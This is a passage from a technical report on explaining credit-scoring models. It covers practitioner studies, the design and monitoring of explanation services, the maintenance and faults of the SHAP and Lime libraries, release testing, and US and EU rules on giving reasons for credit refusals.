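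Bhatt and colleagues are not entirely clear about who receives this information. They say that support staff can pass it on, but also that Organisation A does not show applicants the attributions as reasons for the decision, though it hopes to eventually. Perhaps staff can consult the attributions when a customer asks, while the official letter leaves them out.

Organisation A had also tried LIME and found that its explanations often conflicted with human intuition, which influenced its choice of method. However, intuition is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, as the newsgroup classifier showed.

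### Why explanations stayed with the staff

Organisations generally used their own experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. When an explanation conflicted with the experts' judgement, engineers could investigate, but few organisations wanted a customer to see it first. Some had experts evaluate explanations before users saw them. Interviewees also worried about the time needed to compute explanations and about counterfactuals that nobody could achieve. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal information about the model or its training data.

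An insurer in the study planned to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the plan failed. The calculation, which used the model's internal derivatives, was too slow. When the insurer let it finish, many of the influential customers were the same few unusual drivers for everybody, so the results gave little information about the driver who had asked.

Cloudera Fast Forward Labs reported in 2017 that most of the organisations it interviewed that cared about interpretability had chosen readable models, even though these might be less accurate. Some companies with black-box models refused to discuss them in detail, and Cloudera suspected that regulatory concerns were the reason. These interviews and the 2020 interviews by Bhatt and colleagues do not establish a trend, because the 2020 interviews were meant to cover organisations that deploy explanation methods.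 Many of those organisations also still used simpler models, and one research scientist considered model-agnostic methods "likely overkill" for some of these models.

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, whom they found through acquaintances and referrals. They distinguish between people who build a model, people who look for its faults and people who use its results. Many of those who used the results worked for the same company as the builders, which is partly why an explanation can be in routine use without ever reaching a customer.

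Interviewees were often uneasy about LIME and SHAP. One data scientist in finance found that LIME's results varied greatly with the random seed. He found SHAP consistent but pointed out that it was still an estimate. A data scientist in healthcare said that a ranking of 200 features was no use to doctors, and neither were the top ten if doctors could not act on them.

The clearest production use in the study was at a bank that lends to businesses. When the model led to a refusal, the bank's representative had to give the customer a reason. Representatives also wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for changes that could turn a refusal into an approval. A counterfactual suits this purpose better than an attribution. However, the bank would have to ensure that representatives used it to improve applications honestly and not to find entries that produced an unwarranted approval.

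Explanations also affected relations within companies. One interviewee gave plots and other information to the audit and compliance teams, and as their trust grew, his team gained more freedom in its choice of models. Their trust does not show that the models were safer, since in the experiments by Kaur and colleagues even experienced people accepted faulty models after seeing explanations.

### Signs of wider use

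By 2024, attribution methods were common in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms used AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that 81 percent of respondents who used AI also used an explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* puts the sample at 118 firms, so roughly 70 of them used an explanation method.

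These figures do not show who read the explanations. A firm whose data scientists made one SHAP chart before launch could be counted the same as a firm that explained every refusal. Some Shapley values may also have come from TreeSHAP, which works only on tree-based models and so is not model-agnostic. Nearly half of the firms that used AI said they only partly understood it, so firms that used an explanation method did not always understand their AI.

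Another result is that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent in 2022. A lender that can query a supplier's model but not inspect it needs a model-agnostic method to produce its own explanations.

Hosted explanation services have also grown. In 2017 Cloudera found no company that specialised in explaining black-box models, although some data science platforms included LIME or partial dependence plots. Google and Amazon later added attributions to their cloud services. The Google engineer who traced a fault to an infrastructure migration was using these attributions on a live model. Explanations have also reached people outside engineering, such as the nurses who looked at SHAP explanations from the scheduling system described earlier.

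These cases show that some organisations use explanations for more than debugging, but not how many do. The belief that explanations mostly serve engineers also rests partly on old evidence. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this claim, citing the 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues.

### One explanation in a running service

If the lender refuses an applicant on Monday, replaces its model on Wednesday and receives the applicant's question on Thursday, the service must explain the decision using Monday's model. X-SYS is a general plan for building such a service. It has separate components for storing models, storing data, computing explanations, displaying them, and coordinating and controlling the other four.

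When the lender makes the decision, the data component has to save the applicant's record exactly as the model received it, together with the score and an identifier for the model version. Saving only the application form is not enough, because the software may have filled in missing values or converted categories to numbers before calling the model. One practitioner whom Hong and colleagues interviewed said that when a system went wrong, it was hard to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

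On Thursday, an adviser asks for the explanation. The coordinating component checks that she has permission to see it, then looks for a stored copy. It must search by model version, applicant record, background data, method and settings, because a search by customer number alone may return an explanation of last year's score.

If there is no stored copy, the service computes the explanation at once or queues the request. Labarta and colleagues cite research showing that a delay of more than about a second interrupts a user's train of thought. If the lender needs 10,000 explanations for letters and one machine takes a second for each, the batch takes almost three hours. An adviser's request would wait behind all of them unless urgent requests had their own queue.

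The explanation component then sends perturbed records to the model. They must all go to the same version, which is easy to overlook when a company is gradually moving traffic to a new one. In the two-feature example, the old model returns 0.90 for the applicant, 0.60 for his missed payments with ordinary debt, and 0.50 for the other two records. If the new version returns exactly 0.10 less for every record, either version alone gives Shapley values of 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. But if only the second record goes to the new version, its output is 0.50 instead of 0.60, and both Shapley values become 0.20, which is wrong for either version.

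Organisations also need to version the background data and the sample of training data from which LIME's tabular software builds its explainer. Cloudera's prototype saved this explainer alongside the model and served both through a web interface, which made it easier to keep the model with its matching explainer.

Before storing the result, the service can score the unaltered record again and compare it with Monday's score. A difference indicates the wrong model version or a change in how the software prepared the data. This check would not have caught the mixed explanation above, because the applicant's own record went to the old model and the attributions still added up to 0.40. To prevent that fault, each reply should include the model version that produced it. The service can then save the explanation with its starting value, random seed and the identifiers needed to reproduce it.

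Different readers need different displays. Cloudera's designers first displayed every feature, then tried showing staff only the three most important ones for each customer. They judged, without a controlled experiment, that staff trusted and understood the model less when the other features were hidden. Their final design showed every feature, plus a panel of three features the company could change and the effect of each change on the customer's predicted likelihood of leaving. The panel calculated each effect directly, by running the model on the altered record.

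The last step is review. X-SYS logs what users did as well as what the system returned. The lender could record whether a loan officer opened the explanation, whether she overruled the model and whether the loan was later repaid. These records would help the lender find misleading explanations, but to test fairly whether explanations help, it would still need to compare officers who saw them with officers who did not.

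X-SYS remains a proposal. Labarta and colleagues have built one system with it, SemanticLens, which lets researchers search and adjust the internal components of image models. SemanticLens prepares explanations that take a lot of computation in advance, and each search request specifies the model it concerns. Because SemanticLens needs access to the models' internals, it does not test how X-SYS handles the thousands of queries that LIME or Kernel SHAP would require. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that X-SYS works in other fields or benefits the people who design such systems. They also give no systematic measurements of its performance under realistic load. A lender can use X-SYS as a checklist but would still need to test its own service.

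### When the model changes

The lender also needs to know whether Wednesday's model uses the features differently from Monday's. Many of the practitioners interviewed by Hong and colleagues said that comparing models was essential, but they had no established method or common tools for it. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose explaining the same records with both versions and subtracting:

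Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x).

Here φ is the list of attributions for record x. The method works with any attribution, but Hemmat and Fatemi used a simple one. They replaced one feature at a time with a typical value from the training data and measured how far the score fell. Both versions of the model must use the same typical values, since otherwise a change in those values could look like a change in the model.

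The audit takes little compute. With 12 features, explaining 256 records against one set of typical values takes 3,328 calls to each version of the model, fewer than a single LIME explanation takes at the default setting. The audit shows which features gained or lost influence, and how strongly the size of the attribution change correlates with the size of the output change across records.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of models on three small public datasets of 178 to 1,797 records. When they changed the type of curve that one model could fit to breast cancer data, the records with the largest changes in attribution also had the largest changes in output (a correlation of 0.998). When they changed only the search routine of a nearest-neighbour model, its ten most important features stayed the same, as they should.

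Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as safe when the correlation is below 0.2, the attributions barely change and the top-ten lists overlap by more than 90 percent. They suggest investigating an update when the correlation is below 0.2 but the attributions show a medium or large change. They describe these limits as defaults for tables with 13 to 64 features. They based the limits on the same 45 comparisons and did not test whether the limits would catch harmful updates in a running service.

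Some of the measures are also less informative than they appear. One dataset has only 13 features, so the ten that change most would account for at least 77 percent of any change, even one spread evenly over all the features. A high correlation can also come from tiny changes. On the same dataset, a small adjustment that Hemmat and Fatemi elsewhere call cosmetic had a correlation of 0.956.

A harder case arises in the two-feature example if debt and missed payments always rise together. Suppose an update changes the model's output only for customers with many missed payments but ordinary debt, raising it from 0.60 to 0.80. No such customers exist, so every real customer's score stays the same. But debt's attribution, measured by replacing the applicant's debt with the ordinary level, falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The correlation is undefined because no score has changed, so the suggested limits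 cannot be applied. The lender would have to decide whether customers with this combination might apply in future. If they might, the audit has found a change that a comparison of past decisions would miss.

### Measuring explanations over time

Even if the model stays the same, its explanations may get worse as the customers change. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring this every week by giving each explanation in a sample a score:

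quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability.

Confidence is the share of variation in the predictions explained by the top eight SHAP features. Agreement compares the feature rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability compares explanations of similar decisions from week to week. A decision fails if it scores below 0.75. The share of decisions that fail is called the explainability debt, and the proposed limit is 0.25.

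None of the three parts directly measures fidelity. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong, and an explanation may rightly change from one week to the next. A system could therefore have a good score and inaccurate explanations.

Pathak reports a year-long case study of a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. The system's accuracy stayed the same, but its debt rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.23 in week 52, when auditors arrived. Pathak claims that a trend line had predicted this failure six months earlier, but the published numbers do not support the claim.

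- The trend line supposedly rose by 0.008 a week. The reported values rose by about 0.0024 a week.
- The debt was supposed to pass the limit of 0.25 at week 52. The value for that week is 0.23.
- Transactions above $10,000 supposedly made up 12 percent of the volume and 78 percent of the debt, with 62 percent of them failing. At those rates they would account for only about a third of the debt.

The account of the study is also inconsistent. Pathak writes that the problem went unnoticed because nobody was measuring it, but also that weekly measurements began at launch and raised an alert in week 26. The paper describes applying SHAP's explainer for tree models to part of a neural network that contains no trees. Pathak, the sole author, has applied for a patent covering parts of the method, and the paper does not name the company. The system may well have existed, but the case study is not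 reliable evidence that TRACE works in operation.

Tracking explanations separately for high-value decisions is still sensible, because an overall average can hide failures among them. A lender could start with simpler measures by sampling decisions each week and counting how many explanations arrived on time, reproduced the recorded score and changed little when the service reran them. It could also spot-check large attributions by changing the feature and rerunning the model. Reporting the results separately for large loans and for refusals would show which applicants were getting the worst explanations.

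## The state of the open-source software

Changes to explanation software can alter a lender's explanations even when its model and customers stay the same. Open-source packages such as SHAP and LIME rely on other packages for arithmetic, tables and models, so a lender that installs them depends on those too. A package's releases, tests, corrected errors, maintainers and licence are better evidence of its state than downloads and GitHub stars, which show how many people have noticed it but not whether anyone still repairs it.

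### How developers have maintained SHAP

SHAP introduced a new programming interface in version 0.36, released in August 2020 (*Release notes*, 2026). The developers called the interface a beta and asked users to "refrain from depending on it for production code" until the next release. In that release, which came in November, they applied the beta label only to the explainers for text and images.

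SHAP's development later slowed, with version 0.41 released in June 2022 and version 0.42 in July 2023. Between those releases, users collected fixes in a community fork, a separate copy of the project that anyone could install, and version 0.42 included them. Several of the fixes replaced functions that newer versions of NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow had marked for removal. Until version 0.42, a lender that accepted only official releases had to keep older versions of those libraries or write its own patches for SHAP.

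Releases have since become more regular. According to SHAP's *Contributing guidelines*, a new minor version typically appears every month or two, but the developers took almost 27 months to go from version 0.45 to 0.52, an average of nearly four months per version, with one gap of more than eight months. SHAP 0.54.1 followed in October 2026. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, verified that all 26 of the release's files came from the project's own publishing system. This protects a lender against a substituted file but does not show that the code is correct.

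SHAP's testing has also improved. The guidelines call for tests with every bug fix or new feature, and at least one review before code is merged. Version 0.52 added stored SHAP values to check later versions against, and the release candidate for version 0.53 added tests that compare CPU and GPU results. The developers also ran the tests on a prerelease of Python 3.15 to catch incompatibilities before users encountered them.

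The project still relies heavily on a few people. In March 2024 its developers publicly asked for more maintainers. A single developer, known as CloseChoice, wrote nine of the 17 changes listed for version 0.51, although version 0.52 had 32 first-time contributors. AI systems now also contribute. The notes for version 0.52 credit Claude, Anthropic's AI model, alongside two developers for the largest change. The project accepts AI-assisted code if the person submitting it discloses the use of AI and understands every line. AI contributions may speed up repairs, but they also give the few experienced maintainers more to review.

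SHAP has the MIT licence, which lets a company use and alter the code but gives no warranty. A company may therefore fix a fault itself, but it cannot require the developers to do so. The developers chose the label "Production/Stable" for the package's listing, so the label is weaker evidence of stability than the release record.

### How an upgrade can break a service or change an explanation

Many projects follow semantic versioning, in which a change to the first part of the version number means that existing code may stop working. SHAP does not follow this convention, and the first part of its version number has always been zero. Its developers flag breaking changes in the release notes and usually keep the old behaviour for a while, with a warning. An engineer who looks only at the version number could mistake a breaking release for a routine one.

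SHAP version 0.45 changed the format of explanations for models with several outputs. Earlier versions returned a list with one table of attributions per output, while version 0.45 returned a single array arranged by applicant, feature and output. Suppose a lender's model uses missed payments and debt to predict the probabilities of repayment and default, and the service explains two identical applicants together. Before the upgrade, `values[1][0]` selected the default output and then the first applicant, giving 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. After the upgrade, it selects the second applicant and then the first feature, giving −0.25 and 0.25, the contributions of missed payments to repayment and to default. A program that still labels these numbers "missed payments" and "debt" would wrongly report that missed payments lowered the applicant's probability of default.

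If the service explained one applicant at a time, the same expression would fail because there is no second applicant. That would be much safer, because engineers would notice the failure immediately. According to the notes for version 0.51, the shape of TreeSHAP's output for two-class models also depends on the kind of tree model, so the lender could make the same mistake by changing its model without upgrading SHAP.

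SHAP version 0.47.1, released in March 2025, corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in tree models. The fault appeared with newer versions of scikit-learn, a library for training models, so a lender could have caused it by upgrading scikit-learn without changing SHAP. Suppose a loan applicant's debt figure is missing and the model treats a blank as high debt. The model returns 0.90, and the correct attributions are 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. If the explainer treats the blank as ordinary debt, it calculates an output of 0.60 and attributes 0.10 to missed payments and nothing to debt. The explanation would not show the applicant that supplying the missing figure might have lowered his estimate to 0.60.

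Settings can change explanations in less obvious ways. When a lender supplies a large background dataset, SHAP may use only a sample of it. The library logged no message about this before version 0.52, and Python hides the new message by default, so the lender has to turn it on. According to the January 2019 notes for version 0.28, Kernel SHAP would eventually keep only ten features by default. On a loan file with 12 features, this setting assigns at least two of them a contribution of exactly zero, even if the model uses them. If their true contributions in a linear model were 0.01 each, the other ten features would each receive an extra 0.002, and the total would still be right. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the two features.

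Version 0.52 rebuilt the connection between SHAP's Python code and its native code, the compiled routines that do much of the heavy calculation. A fault in this kind of change usually prevents the package from installing or starting. The release candidate for version 0.53 moved some calculations into C++, including routines that replace the values of absent features. Rewriting a calculation can change rounding or introduce an error in rare cases, although nothing in the release notes indicates that this happened. The rewrite also means SHAP no longer requires the packages Numba and llvmlite, so fewer packages can conflict.

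SHAP's developers generally stop supporting a version of Python three years after its release, and the prebuilt files for SHAP 0.54.1 require Python 3.12 or later. If a lender's setup script installs the newest compatible version of SHAP, two servers with different versions of Python may end up with different versions of SHAP. The same applicant could then get a different explanation depending on which server handled the request.

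### Faults in model-agnostic explainers, TreeSHAP and plots

A fault in the SHAP library does not necessarily affect Kernel SHAP, because the library also contains model-specific methods and many plotting functions. The table gives examples of faults the developers fixed in each part.

| Part of the library | Version | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic explainers | 0.37 (2020) | Kernel SHAP's regression sometimes had equations that could not be solved in the usual way |
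| Model-agnostic explainers | 0.47.0 (2025) | Errors in Kernel SHAP involving log-odds |
| Model-agnostic explainers | 0.52 (2026) | Wrong calculation of the permutation explainer's limit on model calls |
| TreeSHAP | 0.47.1 (2025) | Wrong values for missing data with newer versions of scikit-learn |
| TreeSHAP | 0.51 (2026) | Invalid results with small background datasets |
| TreeSHAP | 0.52 (2026) | Missing values followed a different branch from the original XGBoost model on graphics processors |
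| Plots | 0.41 (2022) | One plot altered the explanation it displayed |
| Plots | 0.47.0 (2025) | Wrong summary figure for models with several classes |
| Plots | 0.48 (2025) | A summary plot displayed only one feature |

The plotting faults matter even when the calculation is right. A loan officer looking at a plot that shows only one feature does not know that the others are missing. A plot that alters the explanation is worse, because a service that draws the chart before saving the numbers may save the altered version.

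Of the 18 bug fixes listed for SHAP version 0.52, none mentions Kernel SHAP and only one mentions another model-agnostic explainer. At least three concern tree models and at least four concern plots. One likely reason is that TreeSHAP has to read each tree library's internal format, which can change when the library is updated. Four consecutive SHAP releases between January and June 2024 repaired or updated the way it reads XGBoost models. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it only calls the prediction function.

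The number of fixes is a poor estimate of the number of faults. TreeSHAP's results are exact, so a user can recognise a small discrepancy as an error. In Kernel SHAP, the same discrepancy looks like sampling noise and may go unreported. The release notes are also brief. For example, the entry "Fix logit errors in KernelExplainer" leaves unclear whether the fault stopped the program or produced wrong attributions. To find out whether a fix affects its own cases, a lender has to run the old and new versions on them.

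### Lime and other packages

LIME's code last changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, a May 2025 record of the package's repository. Between July 2024 and May 2025, SHAP's developers published three versions: 0.47.0, 0.47.1 and 0.47.2.

Lime's development had stalled by May 2025, even though the project had almost 12,000 stars. It had 124 open issues, which included questions and requests as well as faults. This number can't be fairly compared with SHAP's, because the SHAP project automatically closes issues after a long period without activity.

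LIME's four steps have not changed since 2016, so the package may need few changes of its own, but somebody has to adapt it as Python, NumPy and scikit-learn change. A lender that builds a service on Lime should therefore assign an engineer to maintain its own copy, or choose a package whose developers are still publishing corrections. Lime's BSD-2-Clause licence lets the lender alter the code, much as SHAP's does.

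The R package shapr, which computes Shapley values, used to set its random seed to 1 by default, so repeated runs on the same input gave the same result. Its developers removed this default because setting the seed could interfere with code that ran later. A lender that had relied on the old default could then get a different explanation each time it ran the same input. An update to torch, a machine-learning library, also broke one of shapr's estimation methods, but this failure produced an error message. The package's Python counterpart, shaprpy, had no automated tests of its outputs until August 2025, and its developers had listed limited testing as a known problem of the previous version.

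Combining several methods in one service adds further conflicts. In *VitrAI*, Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues (2021) describe a web service that demonstrated LIME, SHAP and two other methods on passenger complaints, photographs of cars and weather records. They found that existing toolkits lacked some methods, displayed explanations inconsistently or depended on outdated packages. Two of the toolkits, iNNvestigate and AI Explainability 360, did not support models built with TensorFlow 2.0. The researchers warned that users might have to retrain existing models to make them compatible.

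Those findings describe the toolkits in 2021, but retraining a model for compatibility remains a bad solution because the new model may make different decisions, and its explanations would not apply to decisions the old model had already made. Hanussek and colleagues ran the parts of their service in separate containers, each with its own packages. A lender can do the same and let the explainer call the model over the network, so the two do not need the same version of TensorFlow. This works for model-agnostic methods but not for TreeSHAP, which needs the model itself.

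A company considering Alibi, DALEX, InterpretML or shapiq should check each for recent fixes, tests on the company's version of Python, more than one active maintainer and a licence that permits the intended use. It should reread the licence at each upgrade, because a project's owner can release later versions under different terms.

### Testing a new release

Hanussek and colleagues could not tell whether their unsatisfactory explanations came from the models, the explanation methods or something else. A release test reduces this uncertainty by changing only the software. The lender should run it before changing SHAP, Python, the model library or the packages they depend on, since the missing-data fault appeared with new versions of scikit-learn.

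1. The engineer records the exact version of every package in the current service, a practice called pinning, and builds a second copy with the proposed versions.
2. She runs both copies on stored reference cases, using the same model, background rows and settings. For each case she has saved the applicant's record, score, starting value and attributions.
3. She checks that the starting value and attributions add up to the score. She takes the attributions from the finished letter and the score from the production model.
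4. She explains a small model whose Shapley values she can calculate exactly, and compares the results.

The third step reveals both errors only if it uses the values in the letter and the score from production. In the example with the changed array, the library's output was correct but the letter was wrong. The letter's values of −0.25 and 0.25 add up to zero, while the actual gap is 0.40, so checking the letter reveals the error. In the missing-data example, the explainer computes 0.60 from the trees, which matches its wrong attributions, so only a comparison with the production score of 0.90 reveals the error.

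A built-in check can fail even when the explanation is correct. Since 2019, SHAP has checked additivity for tree models, meaning that the SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output. Version 0.47.1 corrected an overly tight tolerance and a numerical overflow in this check. An engineer who gets a failure should therefore repeat the sum independently before blaming the explanation or turning the check off.

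Kernel SHAP forces its attributions to add up, so their sum proves little about the individual values. Comparing them with exact values is more informative. The two-feature model should give 0.25 and 0.15, including when the applicant's debt is blank and the model treats a blank as high debt. A linear scorecard with 12 features is also useful, because the engineer can calculate the exact values by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's difference from the background mean. If Kernel SHAP has kept only ten features, at least two of its values will be zero where the exact values are not.

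SHAP's developers added a brute-force explainer in 2019 for checking other explainers' results on small problems. An engineer's own implementation of the Shapley formula, which takes only a few lines, is a preferable check because two explainers in the same library may share the code that replaces absent features. A fault in that code could make both wrong in the same way.

Exact calculations should agree except for tiny rounding differences, which the engineer should allow for. shapr's developers had to adjust their stored-output tests because rounding differed between computers. Sampled explanations need a wider tolerance. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, and she averages 20 runs of each version. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.003. With 200 reference cases and 12 features, she makes 2,400 comparisons. A limit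 of three standard errors would produce six or seven false alarms on average, while a limit of four, or about 0.013, would usually produce none.

The table shows which checks would find the changes described above.

| Change | Sum of attributions | Reference cases | Exact values on a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output array has a new shape | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the test uses the service's own code |
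| Applicant's missing value follows the wrong branch | Yes | Only if a case has a missing value | Only if the test has a missing value |
| Kernel SHAP keeps only ten features | No | Yes, if the omitted contributions exceed the tolerance | Yes, with more than ten features |
| Library uses fewer background rows | No | Yes, if the effect exceeds the tolerance | Only with a large background dataset |
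| Default seed disappears | No | Only if the engineer repeats a run with default settings | No |
| Plot leaves out features | No | Only if she also compares the charts | No |

### Errors the test can miss

Reference cases show differences between versions, but the old version may be the wrong one. An engineer who stored explanations of applicants with missing data before March 2025 could have seen them change when she installed the correction. If she had treated every difference as a failure, she would have rejected the correction and kept the error. When the exact calculation shows that the old version was wrong, the lender also needs to find the letters that the error affected.

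A random sample can easily miss rare cases. If a fault affects one applicant in 500, a random sample of 200 has a 67 percent chance of including none of them. The lender would need about 1,500 random cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. It can get better coverage with fewer cases by choosing records with missing values, unusual categories and very high or low figures.

The sum can also be right even when missing data distorts the starting value. Suppose the only background customer has many missed payments and no debt figure, and the model again treats a blank as high debt. The model gives both him and the applicant 0.90, so there is no gap to explain. An explainer that treats the blank as ordinary debt starts from 0.60 and assigns 0.30 to the applicant's debt. These add up to 0.90, so the check passes. The engineer would find the fault by running the production model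 on the background rows and comparing its average prediction with the starting value.

Small models don't reproduce faults that depend on size, such as running out of memory or exceeding the largest number a program can store, so the lender needs a separate test with the full model and a realistic number of requests. Agreement with the exact Shapley values also doesn't show that the background rows are suitable or the perturbed records realistic, because the exact calculation uses the same rows and replacements.

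## What the law requires of an explanation

The laws that apply to a refused loan give the applicant a right to reasons or to an explanation. The lender has to make sure its software's output satisfies that right, but the laws do not prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other method. Some of the relevant texts are binding, while others only describe how a regulator reads the law, and the regulator can withdraw them.

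### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a complete application to notify the applicant within 30 days. This adverse-action notice must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The deadline leaves plenty of time to compute explanations overnight.

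The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation with it. This interpretation carries more weight than ordinary guidance because the Act protects lenders who follow it in good faith. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

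A notice therefore needs a short, accurate list of the reasons for refusal, but it doesn't need the percentages in a SHAP chart. A program can get the list wrong even when the attributions are correct. For the first applicant in this report, long employment lowered the estimated risk by 3 percentage points. A program that picked the three largest contributions and ignored their signs would list long employment as a reason for refusing him.

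The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a fixed rule rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses after a review, the lender must give reasons from both stages. An attribution describes only the model, so a service that explained every refusal with SHAP would send wrong reasons whenever a rule or an officer decided the case.

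### How Shapley values compare with the accepted methods

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The table applies both methods to an invented scorecard on which more points are better.

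| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Debt | 25 | 45 | 20 | 65 | 40 |
| Length of employment | 40 | 35 | −5 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 130 | 45 | 165 | 80 |

Missed payments rank first in one comparison and debt ranks first in the other, and the CFPB accepts both methods. For a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background data. A lender that uses people who just passed as its background data is therefore following one accepted method exactly, while a lender that uses a random sample of all applicants is approximating the other.

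This match no longer holds when factors interact, because the model then has no separate score for each factor. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results, but it does not explain how to judge similarity for such a model. Kernel SHAP is a reasonable candidate because it gives the accepted answer for additive scorecards, but the official interpretation does not approve it for black-box models.

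When a lender bases a refusal on a credit report and uses a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. Unstable rankings are therefore a greater problem here than under Regulation B, which requires the lender to name the right reasons but not rank them. Disclosing the key factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because the factors that lowered a credit score may differ from the reasons for refusing the loan.

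### What the CFPB said about post-hoc explanations

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations approximate models, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

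The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives two examples of vague reasons. If a model counted an applicant's profession against him, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thought that profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods.

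This limits one remedy for correlated features. Adding up the Shapley values of related features gives a more reliable total, but a broad name for the group may hide the factor that the model used. A lender can calculate the group's total and still name the individual factors in the letter.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked that their methods for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate the methods, and the lenders responded with new procedures and validation reports. The CFPB did not name the methods or specify how accurate they had to be.

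Neither circular remains in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB said it would issue guidance only where the guidance was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also said it was cutting back its own enforcement and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

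Withdrawing the circulars did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation. The circulars had imposed no legal duties of their own, and much of their content restated the binding rules. The withdrawal removed the explicit statement about validating post-hoc explanations, but a lender must still give accurate reasons, and it can't know they are accurate without testing them. Other federal agencies and the states can also enforce consumer-finance law, so lenders still face a risk of enforcement even if the CFPB does less.

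Banks also answer to their supervisors for how they manage models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that called for independent validation and ongoing monitoring of models. Such guidance concerns how a bank controls its own models and does not give a refused applicant a right to reasons. A bank should confirm which version its supervisor now applies.

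### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

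A lender cannot necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) involving the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

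The CJEU explained what the information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna. A mobile operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient. The information CK received even suggested that her credit was very good.

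The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand the decision well enough to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every processing step meets this standard. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

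That suggestion favours counterfactuals, but the word "could" leaves the lender a choice. A single counterfactual may also not be enough, since it does not tell applicants which of their other data the model used. The CJEU did not decide whether a feature attribution is enough. An attribution can show which data counted and in which direction, but most applicants would probably not understand a SHAP chart on its own. Even among the people with machine-learning experience surveyed by Kaur and colleagues, few could accurately describe what such scores meant.

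Companies cannot refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A model-agnostic explanation may reduce such disputes, because it can describe how the applicant's data affected the decision without revealing the formula.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, even when a human makes the final decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

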